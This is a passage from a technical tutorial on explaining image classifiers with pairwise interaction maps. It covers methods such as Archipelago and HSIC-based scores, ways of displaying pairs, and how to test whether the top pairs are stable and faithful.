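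Noise can also inflate the total for the weaker pairs. If the 1,220 weaker pairs had no interaction, but each estimate had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, their magnitudes would add up to about 49. A low share for the top five can therefore mean that the classifier has many weak interactions, or that the analyst drew too few samples. Error bars on the pair scores help to distinguish the two cases. Printing the score of the first omitted pair also helps, by showing whether the cut-off falls in a wide gap or between nearly equal scores.

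### Lines, outlines, matrices and networks

The most direct way to draw a pair is as a line between its two regions, with thickness showing the score and colour showing the sign. Long lines attract more attention than short ones. On a 14-by-14 grid in a 224-by-224 image, a line between the centres of neighbouring patches is 16 pixels long, and one between the centres of opposite corner patches is 294. At equal scores, the longer line covers 18 times as much area. A few distant pairs can therefore make a map look scattered even if most of its pairs are close together. Lines also cross patches that aren't part of the pair.

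Coloured outlines show the shape of each region without drawing lines across the image. Each pair gets its own colour, and the reader looks for the two regions that share it. This becomes difficult when one region belongs to several pairs, because it then needs several outlines. Giving a whole group one colour hides which regions scored highly together.

A matrix can show every pair instead of only the top $k$, with one row and one column per region and a colour in each cell. However, it doesn't preserve the layout of the photograph. If the analyst numbers the patches of a 14-by-14 grid row by row, two patches that touch vertically are 14 rows apart in the matrix. Reordering the rows can make blocks of related regions appear or disappear. With 196 patches, the matrix has 38,416 cells, too many to read one by one.

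A network plot draws each region as a dot and each pair as a connecting line, so a region that interacts with many others is easy to find. Layout software usually places connected dots close together, so two regions at opposite ends of the photograph may end up side by side. With thousands of pairs, the plot still needs a cut-off and, like a map drawn on the image, doesn't show the pairs below it.

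The analyst can also choose one region and draw a heat map of its interactions with all the others, as Torop and colleagues did for their images of a car, a frog and a dog. With 50 superpixels, the map shows the 49 pairs that include the chosen region, or 4% of all 1,225, so choosing a different region gives a different map.

Matrix and network displays also exist for models of tabular data. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) cites work by Inglis and colleagues that uses both for pairs, and presents a tool for larger groups. The tool plots the model's predictions against one input, such as predicted bicycle rentals by hour of the day. The user then adds conditions, such as "weekend" and "winter", and the tool draws a new curve from the recorded cases most similar to the case being examined. Showing every curve quickly cluttered the plot, so the tool shows only the curve for all cases,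 the previous curve and the current one.

One view in FINCH distinguishes an interaction from a separate effect. It shifts the previous curve up or down by the average effect of the new condition and highlights the gap between this shifted curve and the actual one. The separate effects do not account for this gap, so the view makes the same kind of comparison as a pairwise difference. All five machine-learning experts in a study struggled with this view, though three eventually felt they understood it. Kleinau and colleagues conclude that it may need significant reworking or a longer tutorial.

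The study is small and contains no images, but it gives a reason to doubt that readers can understand a line between two patches without further explanation. An analyst can show the comparison by printing the four outputs next to each pair, which is practical for a map of five pairs but not for a matrix of 1,225.

### How Archipelago finds and merges pairs

Archipelago combines a ranking rule, a merging rule and a separate score for the drawing. Its detector, ArchDetect, ideally would average a pair's squared difference over random contexts, with each other region present with probability one half. Since there are too many contexts, Tsang and colleagues use only two of them:

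$$\omega_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\Delta_{ij}(\text{all others present})^2 + \Delta_{ij}(\text{all others removed})^2\Big).$$

The three-region game gives these scores:

| Pair | Difference, third region removed | Difference, third region present | ArchDetect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 2 | 5 | $(4 + 25)/2 = 14.5$ |
| BC | 0 | 3 | $(0 + 9)/2 = 4.5$ |
| AC | −2.5 | 0.5 | $(6.25 + 0.25)/2 = 3.25$ |

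ArchDetect ranks the pairs in the same order as the magnitude of the Shapley interaction index. Squaring the averages instead of averaging the squares would give 12.25, 2.25 and 1, so variation between the two contexts adds 2.25 to each pair's score. With more regions, the two methods can differ more, because ArchDetect leaves out all the contexts in between.

The two contexts keep the computation small. For 50 superpixels, they require 2,552 masked images, compared with 490,000 for 100 random contexts per pair.

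Tsang and colleagues justify each context separately. If a classifier recognises a cat from its ear, nose and fur together, removing two of them from the complete photograph reveals their interaction. The empty context gives all pairs the same background, and Archipelago uses it again later for its contribution scores. They leave out the remaining contexts by assuming that no group of more than three regions interacts *because* some of them show the photograph and others show the baseline. In a sentence, for instance, they expect a mixture of real words and blank tokens to have no special meaning.

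For images, this assumption requires that black superpixels carry no information of their own. A reviewer of Tsang and colleagues' paper doubted that such a baseline is easy to find for deep networks and common datasets. The reviewer also described an interaction that the detector would miss, in a function of ten inputs that returns 1 only if exactly five are on. ArchDetect tests each pair once with all the other inputs on and once with them all off. Ten, nine or eight inputs are on in the first case, and two, one or none in the second, so the function always returns 0. ArchDetect therefore gives every pair a score of 0, although the average squared difference over random contexts is about 1.5. It is unknown how often image classifiers behave like this, but one that has to count several similar parts would be a natural case to test.

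After ranking the pairs, Archipelago merges any that overlap. If the top pairs are ear–muzzle, muzzle–eye and grass–sky, the result is one set with the ear, muzzle and eye, and another with the grass and sky. It merges them because an interaction among three or more regions implies an interaction between every two of them. However, regions can interact in every pair without all of them interacting together. In the earlier example from Liu and colleagues, the two interacting groups share the variable $x_1$, so merging them creates the spurious set of four variables.

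Merging makes the cut-off even more important. In the three-region game, keeping one pair gives the sets {A, B} and {C}. Keeping two pairs, AB and BC, merges the entire image into one set. Tsang and colleagues drew maps from the five highest-ranked pairs for random photographs from the ImageNet test set. The five pairs merged into one set for a Great Dane but stayed separate for a Greater Swiss mountain dog. When they removed the empty context from the ranking rule, the Great Dane's map went from one set to four, and a snow leopard's went from three to one. They also examined how much adding contexts changes the top pairs.

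### Strength and contribution

Archipelago colours each merged set by a second score, ArchAttribute, rather than by ArchDetect's interaction score. ArchAttribute is the set's value $v(S)$, which measures how much the set contributes to the class when it alone is added to the baseline. Each region outside the top pairs gets its own value in the same way.

Tsang and colleagues use the sentence "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" to distinguish a pair's contribution from its pairwise difference. Suppose "bad" alone changes a positive-sentiment score by −2, "awful" alone by −2, and both together by −3. The pair's contribution is −3, but its pairwise difference is $-3 + 2 + 2 = 1$, because the second word lowers the score less than it would alone. A display that coloured the pair by its difference would show two negative words as positive. Tsang and colleagues consider this misleading and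 criticise Shapley-Taylor scores and Integrated Hessians for it.

Contributions have a blind spot of their own. The three classifiers from the first table of the ear-and-muzzle example have the following scores:

| Classifier | Pairwise difference | ArchDetect score | Contribution of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the evidence | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Needs both regions | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Needs either region | −4 | 16 | 4 |

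ArchDetect separates the additive classifier from the other two, but it gives the same score to the classifier that needs both regions and the one that needs either. Their merged sets also have the same contribution. The sign of the pairwise difference would distinguish these two classifiers, but ArchDetect squares the difference and loses the sign. An analyst who uses Archipelago can keep the two signed differences, which are already available, and print them next to the contribution.

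The contributions add up to the classifier's output if the sets do not interact. In that case, the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each set, and keeping a set alone on the baseline isolates its function. In the three-region game with one top pair, {A, B} gets 6 and {C} gets 3, for a total of 9. The output is 9.5, and the missing 0.5 is the combined effect of all interactions between C and the other two regions. Keeping two pairs makes the total exact, but only because a single set then covers the whole image. The sets can interact strongly even when the gap between the total and the output is small, as here, where the gap is the sum of dividends of −2.5 and 3.

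In their image figures, Tsang and colleagues drew coloured outlines only around the sets that support the predicted class, for clarity. A set that counts strongly against the class therefore has no outline, even if its pairs ranked at the top.

### Archipelago's test on labelled segments

Tsang and colleagues tested the contribution scores on a ResNet-152 network with photographs from COCO, a dataset in which people outlined and labelled objects. They used these labels to compute each method's AUC, which here is the probability that a segment with a matching label gets a higher score than one without. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

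| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.530 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.626 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.786 |
| ArchAttribute | 0.919 |

These figures use only the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores, so they don't show how the methods rank the segments in between. Several competing methods also scored only pairs of regions, because computing scores for larger groups was impractical. Segments covering many superpixels were therefore at a disadvantage under those methods.

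The test also rewards contribution rather than interaction. Either of two parts of a dog may be enough for the classifier to recognize it, in which case their interaction is negative even though both show the dog. A correct interaction index would then give a low score to a segment with the right label. Integrated Gradients, which scores only single inputs, did better than both Shapley indices. The AUC of 0.530 therefore shows that interaction scores are a poor guide to which segments contain the object, but not that they measure interactions badly.

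Agreement with object labels doesn't prove that a method is faithful either. If a classifier recognises boats mainly from the surrounding water, a faithful method should score the water highly and would lose points for it. A reviewer of Tsang and colleagues' paper made this objection, noting that the model may rely on different evidence than people do. Tsang and colleagues describe their aim as coherence, meaning agreement with what people already believe, which the test does measure. Another reviewer saw no evidence that a higher test score makes an explanation easier to interpret and suggested a study with human participants.

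Another reviewer pointed out that the results do not show whether the advantage comes from ArchDetect, ArchAttribute or their combination. To find out, an analyst could keep ArchAttribute and replace the ranking rule, for instance with the magnitude of the Shapley interaction index. The paper does test ArchDetect alone on functions with known interactions.

### Ranking patch pairs by statistical dependence

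Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, rank pairs without computing pairwise differences. They divide an image into a 7-by-7 grid and keep each patch with probability one half, replacing the others with black. They then measure how strongly the classifier's output depends on whether a patch is visible, using the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistical measure of dependence. If $\mathcal{H}_i$ is the score of one patch and $\mathcal{H}_{(i,j)}$ the joint score of two, the interaction is

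$$\mathcal{H}_{i \times j} = \mathcal{H}_{(i,j)} - \mathcal{H}_i - \mathcal{H}_j.$$

The same masked images are used to score all 49 patches and 1,176 pairs. Novello and colleagues used 764 or 1,536 masked images for single-patch maps, far fewer than would be needed to make four for every context of every pair.

Subtracting the individual scores from the joint score works only with a suitable kernel, the function that HSIC uses to measure how similar two inputs are. Novello and colleagues show this with a function that returns 1 if its first input is low and exactly one of the other two is high. The second and third inputs interact as a pair, while the first has an individual effect but no pair interaction with either. With a common kernel, the joint score was 0.0136 for the first and second inputs and 0.0029 for the second and third. A top-1 map of joint scores would therefore show the wrong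 pair, and the subtraction does not reliably correct this with that kernel. For patches that are present with probability one half, Novello and colleagues derive a kernel for which the subtraction works.

With their kernel, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathcal{H}_{i \times j} = \frac{D^2}{16},$$

where $D$ is a distance between two distributions of outputs. One comes from the masked images that show both patches or neither, and the other from those that show exactly one. If $D$ compared only the averages, it would be half the magnitude of the Banzhaf interaction index. In the three-region game, for example, the averages for AB are 4.625 and 2.875, which differ by 1.75, and the index is 3.5.

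However, Novello and colleagues compare outputs with a bell-shaped kernel, which is sensitive to the whole distribution, so even an additive classifier can produce a positive score. Suppose the ear and muzzle each add 2 to the logit. The output is 4 when both are visible, 0 when neither is, and 2 when exactly one is. The first two cases together average 2, the same as the third, but their outputs are distributed differently. If the kernel's width is 2, the median output, the pair scores 0.022, which is 41% of the 0.054 that each single patch scores, although the pairwise difference is zero. In a real image, 47 other patches also vary, so the size of this effect may be quite different. A high score shows that the output depends on the two patches jointly, but the analyst would need to compute pairwise differences to establish a non-additive interaction.

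The image figure shows heat maps for single patches in one row and the strongest pairs, marked in red, in another. The table gives the highest scores for each of its four photographs.

| Photograph | Strongest single patch | Strongest pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | 40.6 | 19.6 | 0.48 |
| Skiers on a mountain | 11.4 | 6.6 | 0.58 |
| Puma | 8.2 | 9.2 | 1.12 |
| Roof | 18.8 | 6.3 | 0.34 |

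The strongest pair in the puma photograph is the left and right whiskers. It scores higher than the most important single patch, which covers an eye and part of the forehead. In the other photographs, the marked pairs include one that links part of the mountain to one of the skiers and another that links two corners of the roof. Novello and colleagues conclude that some interactions matter as much as important single patches.

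They also state that not all images have significant interactions, and that they chose these examples for teaching purposes. The figure therefore shows what a clear result can look like, but not how often one occurs. HSIC scores cannot be negative, so they don't show whether the red patches reinforce or duplicate each other. For the same reason, sampling error tends to raise the highest of the 1,176 estimates. An analyst can check for this by randomly reassigning the outputs to the masks, recomputing all the pair scores and recording the highest one. Repeating this many times shows how high the top pair would score by chance, which gives a threshold below which pairs should be left off the map.

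## Testing whether the top pairs are stable

A top-$k$ map can look wrong because it is scattered or unstable. It is scattered if its pairs link regions that are far apart or on the background, and unstable if repeating the computation produces different pairs. An analyst can see scatter in a single map but needs at least two to detect instability.

### Scatter and instability are separate problems

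Suppose a classifier's logit is the product of the brightness of two patches, one in the top-left corner of a 14-by-14 grid and one in the bottom-right. With a black baseline and exact values, these two patches are always the top pair, and the line connecting them is 294 pixels long. The map is stable and correct even though it is as scattered as possible.

Now suppose a dog covers 10 patches, the 45 pairs among them all have the same true score, and every other pair scores zero. A little sampling noise then determines which five of the 45 pairs rank highest. Two runs would share only 11% of their top five on average, yet every map would show a compact cluster of lines on the dog.

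Scattered interactions can be a true property of the classifier. Liu and colleagues point out that an interaction in an image is a group of pixels that are "not necessarily connected", so instead of drawing interactions as superpixels, they added up the strengths of all the groups containing each pixel and drew the totals as a heat map. Two of the pairs that Novello and colleagues marked, the puma's left and right whiskers and the skier with part of the mountain, also consist of separate areas. A classifier could plausibly compare the two sides of a face. The link between skier and mountain is harder to judge by eye, so an analyst would want to see it again in a second run before interpreting it.

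A compact map can still be a poor one, since pairs that interact only because a patch border splits an object also lie close together in every run.

### Pairs that rank highly by chance

Suppose a classifier has no interactions, and each estimated score has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero. The standard error is the standard deviation of that error. Each score then has a 0.27% chance of lying more than three standard errors from zero, so thousands of pairs will produce several such scores on average.

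| | 50 superpixels | 14-by-14 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 1,225 | 19,110 |
| Expected number beyond 3 standard errors | 3.3 | 52 |
| Typical size of the highest score, in standard errors | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Typical size of the fifth-highest score | 2.9 | 3.7 |

On the grid, chance alone produces enough seemingly significant pairs to fill ten top-5 maps. With superpixels, it typically produces three, and pairs just under the limit of three standard errors take the other two places. If the errors are independent, all five pairs exceed the limit in about a quarter of such maps.

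The errors are often not independent, because many pairs use the same masked images. Suppose the analyst scores all pairs in the empty context with randomly sampled fills, and an unlucky fill makes the value of the ear alone too low by 0.5. The scores of all 49 pairs that contain the ear are then too high by 0.5. The expected number of pairs that rank at the top by chance stays the same, but several of them now include the ear, which makes the ear look central to the whole prediction on the map.

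Pairs that score high by chance also displace real interactions from the map. Suppose five of the 1,225 pairs have a true score of three standard errors and the others have a true score of zero. A top-5 map would then contain two or three of the real pairs on average, and two runs would share about one pair. Using four times as many contexts would halve the standard error, so the real pairs would have a true score of six standard errors, and nearly every top-5 map would contain exactly those five.

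An analyst can raise the limit to guard against pairs that score high by chance. The limit has to be 4.1 standard errors for 1,225 pairs, or 4.7 for 19,110, to keep the chance of any false pair below 5%. Alternatively, the analyst can choose the top five pairs with one set of masked images and score only those five again with a fresh set. The selection does not inflate the new scores, and a limit of 2.6 standard errors is enough because only five pairs are tested. At 100 contexts per pair, the second round needs 2,000 masked images, compared with 490,000 for a first round with 1,225 pairs.

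### Overlap and rank correlation

The overlap of two top-$k$ lists $L_1$ and $L_2$ is the share of pairs that they have in common:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|L_1 \cap L_2|}{k}.$$

Suppose two runs on the same photograph give these lists:

| Rank | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ear–muzzle | muzzle–eye |
| 2 | muzzle–eye | ear–muzzle |
| 3 | ear–eye | fur–collar |
| 4 | fur–grass | ear–eye |
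| 5 | grass–sky | sky–tree |

The lists share three pairs, so their overlap is $3/5 = 0.6$. Two random top-5 lists from 1,225 pairs would have an average overlap of 0.004, so 0.6 is far above chance even though two of the five pairs changed. The Jaccard coefficient would be 0.43, because it divides by the seven distinct pairs in the two lists instead of by five.

Rank correlation compares the order of the pairs. Spearman's version is

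$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two runs. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Among the three shared pairs, the first two swap places and the third stays last, so $\rho = 1 - 12/24 = 0.5$.

Rank correlation over all 1,225 pairs is a poor measure of whether a top-5 map is stable. If the same five strong pairs lead both lists and the other 1,220 are ordered by noise, the top-5 overlap is 1 but the correlation is only about 0.01. Swapping the top five pairs with the next five, with the rest of the order unchanged, gives an overlap of 0 and a correlation above 0.999. An analyst who maps only a few pairs should therefore report the overlap, and add the rank correlation if readers will use the full list.

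A weakness of overlap is that a tiny change in score can replace a pair near the cut-off. If the true scores of two pairs differ by one standard error, independent errors put them in the wrong order 24% of the time. With a gap of three standard errors, this happens 2% of the time. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found the same relation for single features in synthetic tests with 5 and 10 features, where the top-$k$ list became more stable as the features' score distributions moved apart. For three explanation methods, the measured separation depended little on the number of runs, although five runs overstated it on one dataset. None of the data were images, and an image has far more pairs than these datasets have features.

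Overlap can also be too strict on a fine grid. If both ends of a line move by one patch, a reader hardly notices, but the pair no longer counts as a match. The analyst can instead count two pairs as the same if each end lies within one patch of its counterpart. On a 14-by-14 grid, a random pair would match one of five given pairs about 2% of the time under this rule, so the looser count still separates agreement from chance.

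If the analyst adds pairs until their scores reach a given share of the total, the length of the list can also change between runs. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) gives a condition under which the length is likely to stay the same. Let $\tau$ be the required share and $k$ the number of average scores needed to reach it. Suppose the first $k$ average scores add up to at least $\tau + \delta$, the first $k-1$ add up to at most $\tau - \delta$, and the variances of the first $k$ scores add up to at most $\varepsilon\delta^2/2$. Then the length stays at $k$ with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$.

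The condition requires the last selected pair to contribute at least $2\delta$. In the earlier invented example, where it took 565 pairs to reach half the total magnitude, each weak pair contributed less than 0.08% of the total. The margin $\delta$ would have to be less than 0.04%, and few real estimates would be that precise. The proposition also assumes that the scores are independent and add up to 1. Scores that vary can't satisfy both assumptions, because when one rises, another has to fall. An analyst should therefore use the variance of the running total instead of adding up the separate variances. Even then, the number of pairs can stay constant while the pairs themselves change.

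### Varying one thing at a time

The analyst should start from one complete set of choices and change only one at a time. If two maps differ in seed, baseline and regions at once, nobody can tell which difference changed the pairs.

| What changes | What a different list means |
|---|---|
| Random seed for contexts, fills or noisy copies | Estimation error |
| Baseline | An answer to a different question |
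| Division into regions | An answer to a different question, about other groups of pixels |
| Slight noise on the photograph | A classifier, or a method, that is sensitive near this photograph |
| Retrained network | Another classifier, which may rely on other interactions |

Changing the seed is the only change that keeps the quantity being estimated the same. More samples reduce the differences between seeds, but not the differences caused by changing other settings. For example, changing the interaction index changes the quantity being estimated, as in the three-region game.

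The comparison between seeds comes first because the other comparisons depend on it. If the overlap is 0.9 between seeds and 0.3 between a black and a grey baseline, the baseline clearly matters. If the overlap between seeds is only 0.35, the same 0.3 between baselines is no evidence that the baseline matters. Ten seeds give 45 pairs of lists to compare, and the analyst can also count how often each pair of regions appears in the top five. A pair that appears in nine runs out of ten deserves more trust than one that appears in three. If the analyst pools all ten runs, the final map is more stable than the overlap between single runs suggests, because its standard errors are about a third as large as those of a single run.

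Each seed must draw new masked images, because runs that reuse the same images share their errors and agree more than independent runs would. Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that the formula is right. The pseudocode of MultiSHAP, for instance, would estimate the wrong index with every seed. Stable summary metrics don't prove that the pairs are stable either. Mehrotra and colleagues ran H-Sets five times with different starting pixels, but they compared faithfulness and sparsity, not the overlap of the pairs.

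Changing the baseline can reverse a score's sign even when neither score contains an error, as in the constructed case with a dark and a bright region. An analyst can report which pairs stay at the top under several baselines, but shouldn't treat the pairs that change as noise.

Two divisions don't share the same regions, so the regions must be matched before the top pairs can be compared. One solution is to treat two regions as the same if their Jaccard coefficient is above 0.5. Each region then has at most one match in the other division, because the match must cover more than half of it. Two pairs match if both of their regions do. For a grid, the mildest test is to shift all borders by half a patch. Pairs that disappear after the shift probably arose because a border cut through an object.

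When slight noise is added to the photograph, the analyst can calculate a limit on how much the scores change. If the noise changes each of the classifier's outputs on the masked images by at most $\epsilon$, a pairwise difference changes by at most $4\epsilon$, and two pairs can swap places only if their scores are within $8\epsilon$ of each other. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, only pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.16 can swap. The same limit applies to averages over contexts if the contexts stay fixed. Scores from second derivatives have no such limit, because a function's curvature can change a lot even when its values change very little.

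### Comparing scatter with chance

To measure scatter, the analyst divides the distance between the centres of the two regions in each drawn pair by the image's side length, then averages over the map. Two random points in a square are on average 0.52 of a side apart, or 117 pixels in a 224-by-224 image. A map whose average is close to 0.52 is no more compact than one with lines drawn between random points.

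However, the average distance over five pairs varies a lot. About 95% of random top-5 maps have an average between 0.30 and 0.74, so a single map with an average of 0.40 is no evidence that interacting regions lie close together. An average of 0.40 over 100 images would be strong evidence, because the standard deviation of the chance value falls from 0.11 to 0.011. For superpixels, the analyst should draw the random pairs from the same superpixels, because their sizes and positions affect the distances.

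The top pairs may also be close together because they lie on the same object. If a dog fills a square half as wide as the image, random pairs within that square are on average only 0.26 apart, so an average of 0.26 for the top pairs would not by itself show that nearby parts interact more than distant ones. Blücher and colleagues found the largest interactions between superpixels that were also individually important, so a fairer comparison would use random pairs of important regions.

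The number of pairs that touch the background should also be compared with the number expected by chance. If 20 of 50 superpixels lie on the object, only 190 of the 1,225 pairs lie entirely on it, and the other 84% include at least one background superpixel. Random selection would therefore put about four background pairs in a top-5 map, although that many may look like a serious failure.

The distance can also show whether noise causes the scatter. Suppose the regions in real interactions are 0.2 apart on average in a set of images, and half the pairs on the maps are there by chance, with distances like those of random pairs. The average distance is then about 0.36. As the analyst adds contexts, the chance pairs disappear and the average falls towards 0.2. If it stays at 0.36 while the overlap between seeds approaches 1, more sampling won't make the map more compact. The long distances then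 come from the classifier or from the choice of baseline and regions.

### Archipelago's test with added contexts

Tsang and colleagues examined how the top pairs from ArchDetect, Archipelago's detector, change when the average covers more than its two contexts. They used a ResNet-152 image classifier, 100 random ImageNet test images, quickshift superpixels and a black baseline. For each number of contexts $n$, up to ten, they measured how much the top 5 and top 10 pairs from the first $n$ contexts overlapped with those from the first $n-1$.

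They compared two sequences of contexts. One contained only random contexts. The other began with ArchDetect's two contexts, first the one with all other regions present and then the empty one, and continued with random contexts.

With ArchDetect's sequence, the overlap was very low at $n = 2$, lower than with random contexts. It jumped at $n = 3$ and then levelled off quickly. Tsang and colleagues conclude that the experiment supports leaving out the remaining contexts. They argue that scoring in the empty context finds pairs that scoring in the complete photograph misses, and that a third context adds little.

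The low overlap at $n = 2$ is good evidence that the top pairs depend strongly on which of the two contexts is used. A map based only on the complete photograph would therefore look quite different from ArchDetect's, which supports using both contexts.

The high overlap afterwards is weaker evidence, because each new context has less influence on the average. The second makes up half of it and the tenth only a tenth. Suppose a pair's squared differences were completely unrelated from one context to the next, but equally variable. The scores after $n-1$ and $n$ contexts would still have a correlation of

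$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}},$$

which is 0.71 for two contexts, 0.82 for three and 0.95 for ten. The overlap would rise even if there were no lasting ranking to find. Small changes can also accumulate. If a top-10 list loses one pair at each step, the overlap between successive lists is always 0.9, but by the tenth context only two of ArchDetect's ten pairs may be left.

The jump at $n = 3$ is larger than this calculation suggests, and differences in scale between contexts may explain it. Suppose pair P has a squared difference of 1 with all other regions present and 0 in the empty context, while pair Q has 0 and 9. P leads after one context, but Q leads after two, with an average of 4.5 to P's 0.5. If a third, random context adds a squared difference of 2 for P and 0 for Q, Q still leads by 3 to 1, although P has the larger value in two of the three contexts. One context with large differences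 would therefore produce a low overlap at $n = 2$ and a high one at $n = 3$. We don't know whether this happened in the ImageNet experiment, but an analyst could find out by ranking the pairs in each context separately.

A more direct test of the shortcut would compare ArchDetect's top pairs with the pairs that score highest on average across several hundred random contexts, excluding the two ArchDetect uses. A high overlap would show that two contexts are enough to find those pairs.

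The experiment doesn't measure noise between runs. ArchDetect uses two fixed contexts and a fixed baseline, so it returns the same map every time it is given the same superpixels. Its overlap between seeds is therefore always 1, whether or not the pairs are the right ones.

### Repeated runs on single superpixels

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much the top pairs in image maps overlap between runs, or how scattered those pairs are. The closest recent results are about single superpixels.

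*Inpainting Insights* (2026) compares LIME with LILI and LIME-G, two variants for inpainted images. For each of 100 images, it computes 10 explanations with the same superpixels but different masked images. It then takes the 10 superpixels with the largest average weights and measures how well the runs agree on their order using Kendall's $W$, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). With $m$ runs and no ties, the average rank correlation between pairs of runs is $(mW-1)/(m-1)$.

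| Method | Kendall's $W$ | Equivalent average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.889 | 0.88 |
| LILI | 0.852 | 0.84 |
| LIME-G | 0.723 | 0.69 |

The agreement is high for LIME and LILI, but it covers only the order within one set of 10 superpixels chosen after averaging all the runs, so it doesn't show whether each run would have selected the same 10. Higher agreement also doesn't necessarily mean a better method, because a simple fill can give very repeatable results from an unnatural test.

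*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses the average rank correlation directly, over all regions and all pairs of runs, and also keeps the superpixels fixed. Both measures would work unchanged for pairwise scores, but the values above probably don't apply to them. An image with 50 superpixels has 1,225 pairs that could take the top places, and each pairwise difference combines four noisy values instead of two.

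Novello and colleagues compared short runs with a long one instead of with each other. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they computed a reference map from 13,000 masked images and tracked how quickly the rank correlation with it rose as they added samples. Their dependence score approached its reference faster than two older methods, RISE and Sobol, approached theirs. This test also covered only single patches. Because each method had its own reference, the test measures how quickly a method's map converges, but not whether the map is correct.

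### Retrained networks

Training a network involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the images, so two networks with the same design and similar accuracy can respond to different details. Evidence on how this affects explanations comes from studies of saliency maps, which are heat maps of how strongly the output responds to each pixel, so it applies only indirectly to pairs of regions.

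Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, trained separate ResNet-18 networks on non-overlapping parts of CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they downloaded two trained EfficientNet-B0 networks from different software packages. They compared the two networks' maps for the same test images using structural similarity, a score that compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. The similarity was relatively low for almost all methods. The networks differed in more than their random seed, because the CIFAR-10 networks were trained on different images and the ImageNet networks came from different developers.

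Averaging the map within superpixels made the two networks' maps considerably more similar. Gong and colleagues prove that this averaging can never move a map further from the one that unlimited training data would give, as long as both maps are averaged in the same way. Averaging cancels noise that varies from pixel to pixel within a region, but not an error shared by the whole region. However, part of the measured gain may arise because both averaged maps can change only at the same superpixel borders, which makes their patterns partly match whatever the values are.

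Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a map with one region for the whole image would never change its pattern. Gong and colleagues therefore also measured the insertion score, where higher is better. For simple gradients on ImageNet, grouping similar neighbouring pixels into superpixels raised the score from 54.2% with single pixels to 62.9%, while grouping pixels at random lowered it to 42.9%.

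Whether a difference between two networks counts as an error depends on what the map is used for. Gong and colleagues note that the difference matters less for debugging, where the explanation should describe one particular network. It is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to use the map to learn which parts of an eye scan indicate a disease, because the answer shouldn't depend on the network's initial weights.

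Liu and colleagues argue for a stricter requirement, that one or two extra rounds of training should change interaction scores only slightly, because otherwise nobody could tell which result is correct. Their method computes interaction strengths from the network's connection weights, each divided by the largest weight. They prove that if no scaled weight changes by more than $\delta$, the strength of an interaction found both before and after the change differs by at most a constant times $\delta$.

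The theorem doesn't cover a network retrained from scratch. Its hidden units may compute the same features in a different order, which makes $\delta$ large even if the two networks compute the same function. The argument for demanding stability also doesn't apply if extra training changes which regions the classifier combines, because a faithful score has to change too.

An analyst can separate the two causes for a pairwise map by training several networks and computing each network's map with several seeds. If the overlap is 0.9 between seeds and 0.3 between networks, the networks themselves differ in their top pairs. The choice of regions makes this comparison harder. For single-region maps on ImageNet, Gong and colleagues found 1,000 to 2,000 superpixels a good compromise between stability and faithfulness. Even 1,000 superpixels form 499,500 pairs, and about 1,350 would exceed three standard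 errors by chance.

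## Testing the scores against the classifier

A stable map can still be wrong. An analyst could remove each region from the complete image in turn, record how far the output falls, and score each pair by multiplying the two falls. With a fixed baseline, this product score is identical in every run, but it doesn't measure interaction. If the ear independently adds 3 to the logit, the muzzle 2 and the grass 1, the products are 6 for ear and muzzle, 3 for ear and grass, and 2 for muzzle and grass. Yet all three pairwise differences are zero, because the regions contribute independently. The product score is therefore useful for testing the checks themselves. If it passes a check, that check doesn't distinguish an interaction map from a list of important regions.

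### Deleting and inserting regions

The deletion and insertion tests that Prabhakaran and colleagues used for MorphoSHAP need an ordered list of regions. For a pair map, the analyst can order the regions by their first appearance in the ranked list of pairs. Covering them one by one in that order gives the deletion curve, which should fall early, and restoring them gives the insertion curve, which should rise early.

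The decoy passes this test because covering its top pair, the ear and the muzzle, lowers the logit from 6 to 1, the largest drop from covering any two regions.

A deletion curve also lacks one of the four values in a pairwise difference. Suppose the logit is 10 for the complete photograph, 8 without the ear, and 4 without the ear and muzzle. If $m$ is the logit when only the muzzle is missing, the difference is

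$$10 - m - 8 + 4 = 6 - m.$$

The regions are additive if $m = 6$, reinforce each other if $m = 4$, and are partly redundant if $m = 9$. All three cases have the same deletion curve, but one more masked image would distinguish them.

The sign of a pair's score doesn't affect the curve either. *SVARM-IQ* describes a vision transformer for which three patches containing a dog's eyes are each important on their own but have strongly negative pair scores, because one of them is nearly enough for the classification. A map that wrongly showed these patches as reinforcing each other would rank the same patches first and get the same curve.

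Interactions can still influence a deletion score. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares two versions of the Sobol method, one that ranks regions by their separate effects and one that also counts their interactions with all other regions. On a ResNet50V2, including interactions improved the deletion score from 0.170 to 0.121, where lower is better. This suggests that counting interactions helps find important regions. But both versions give one number per region, so the comparison doesn't test which pairs interact.

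Baniecki and colleagues adapted the test to pair scores. For each number of regions $k$, they predict the output for a set of $k$ regions by adding up its single effects and pair scores, and search for the sets with the highest and lowest predictions. They then run the model on both sets and add up the differences between the two outputs over all $k$. Suppose the ear alone gives an output of 4, the muzzle alone gives 4, both together still give 4, and a collar always adds 1. The Shapley values are 2, 2 and 1, so a ranking of single regions selects the ear and muzzle for $k = 2$, with an output of 4. With a pair score of −4 for the ear and muzzle, the search selects the ear and collar instead, with an output of 5.

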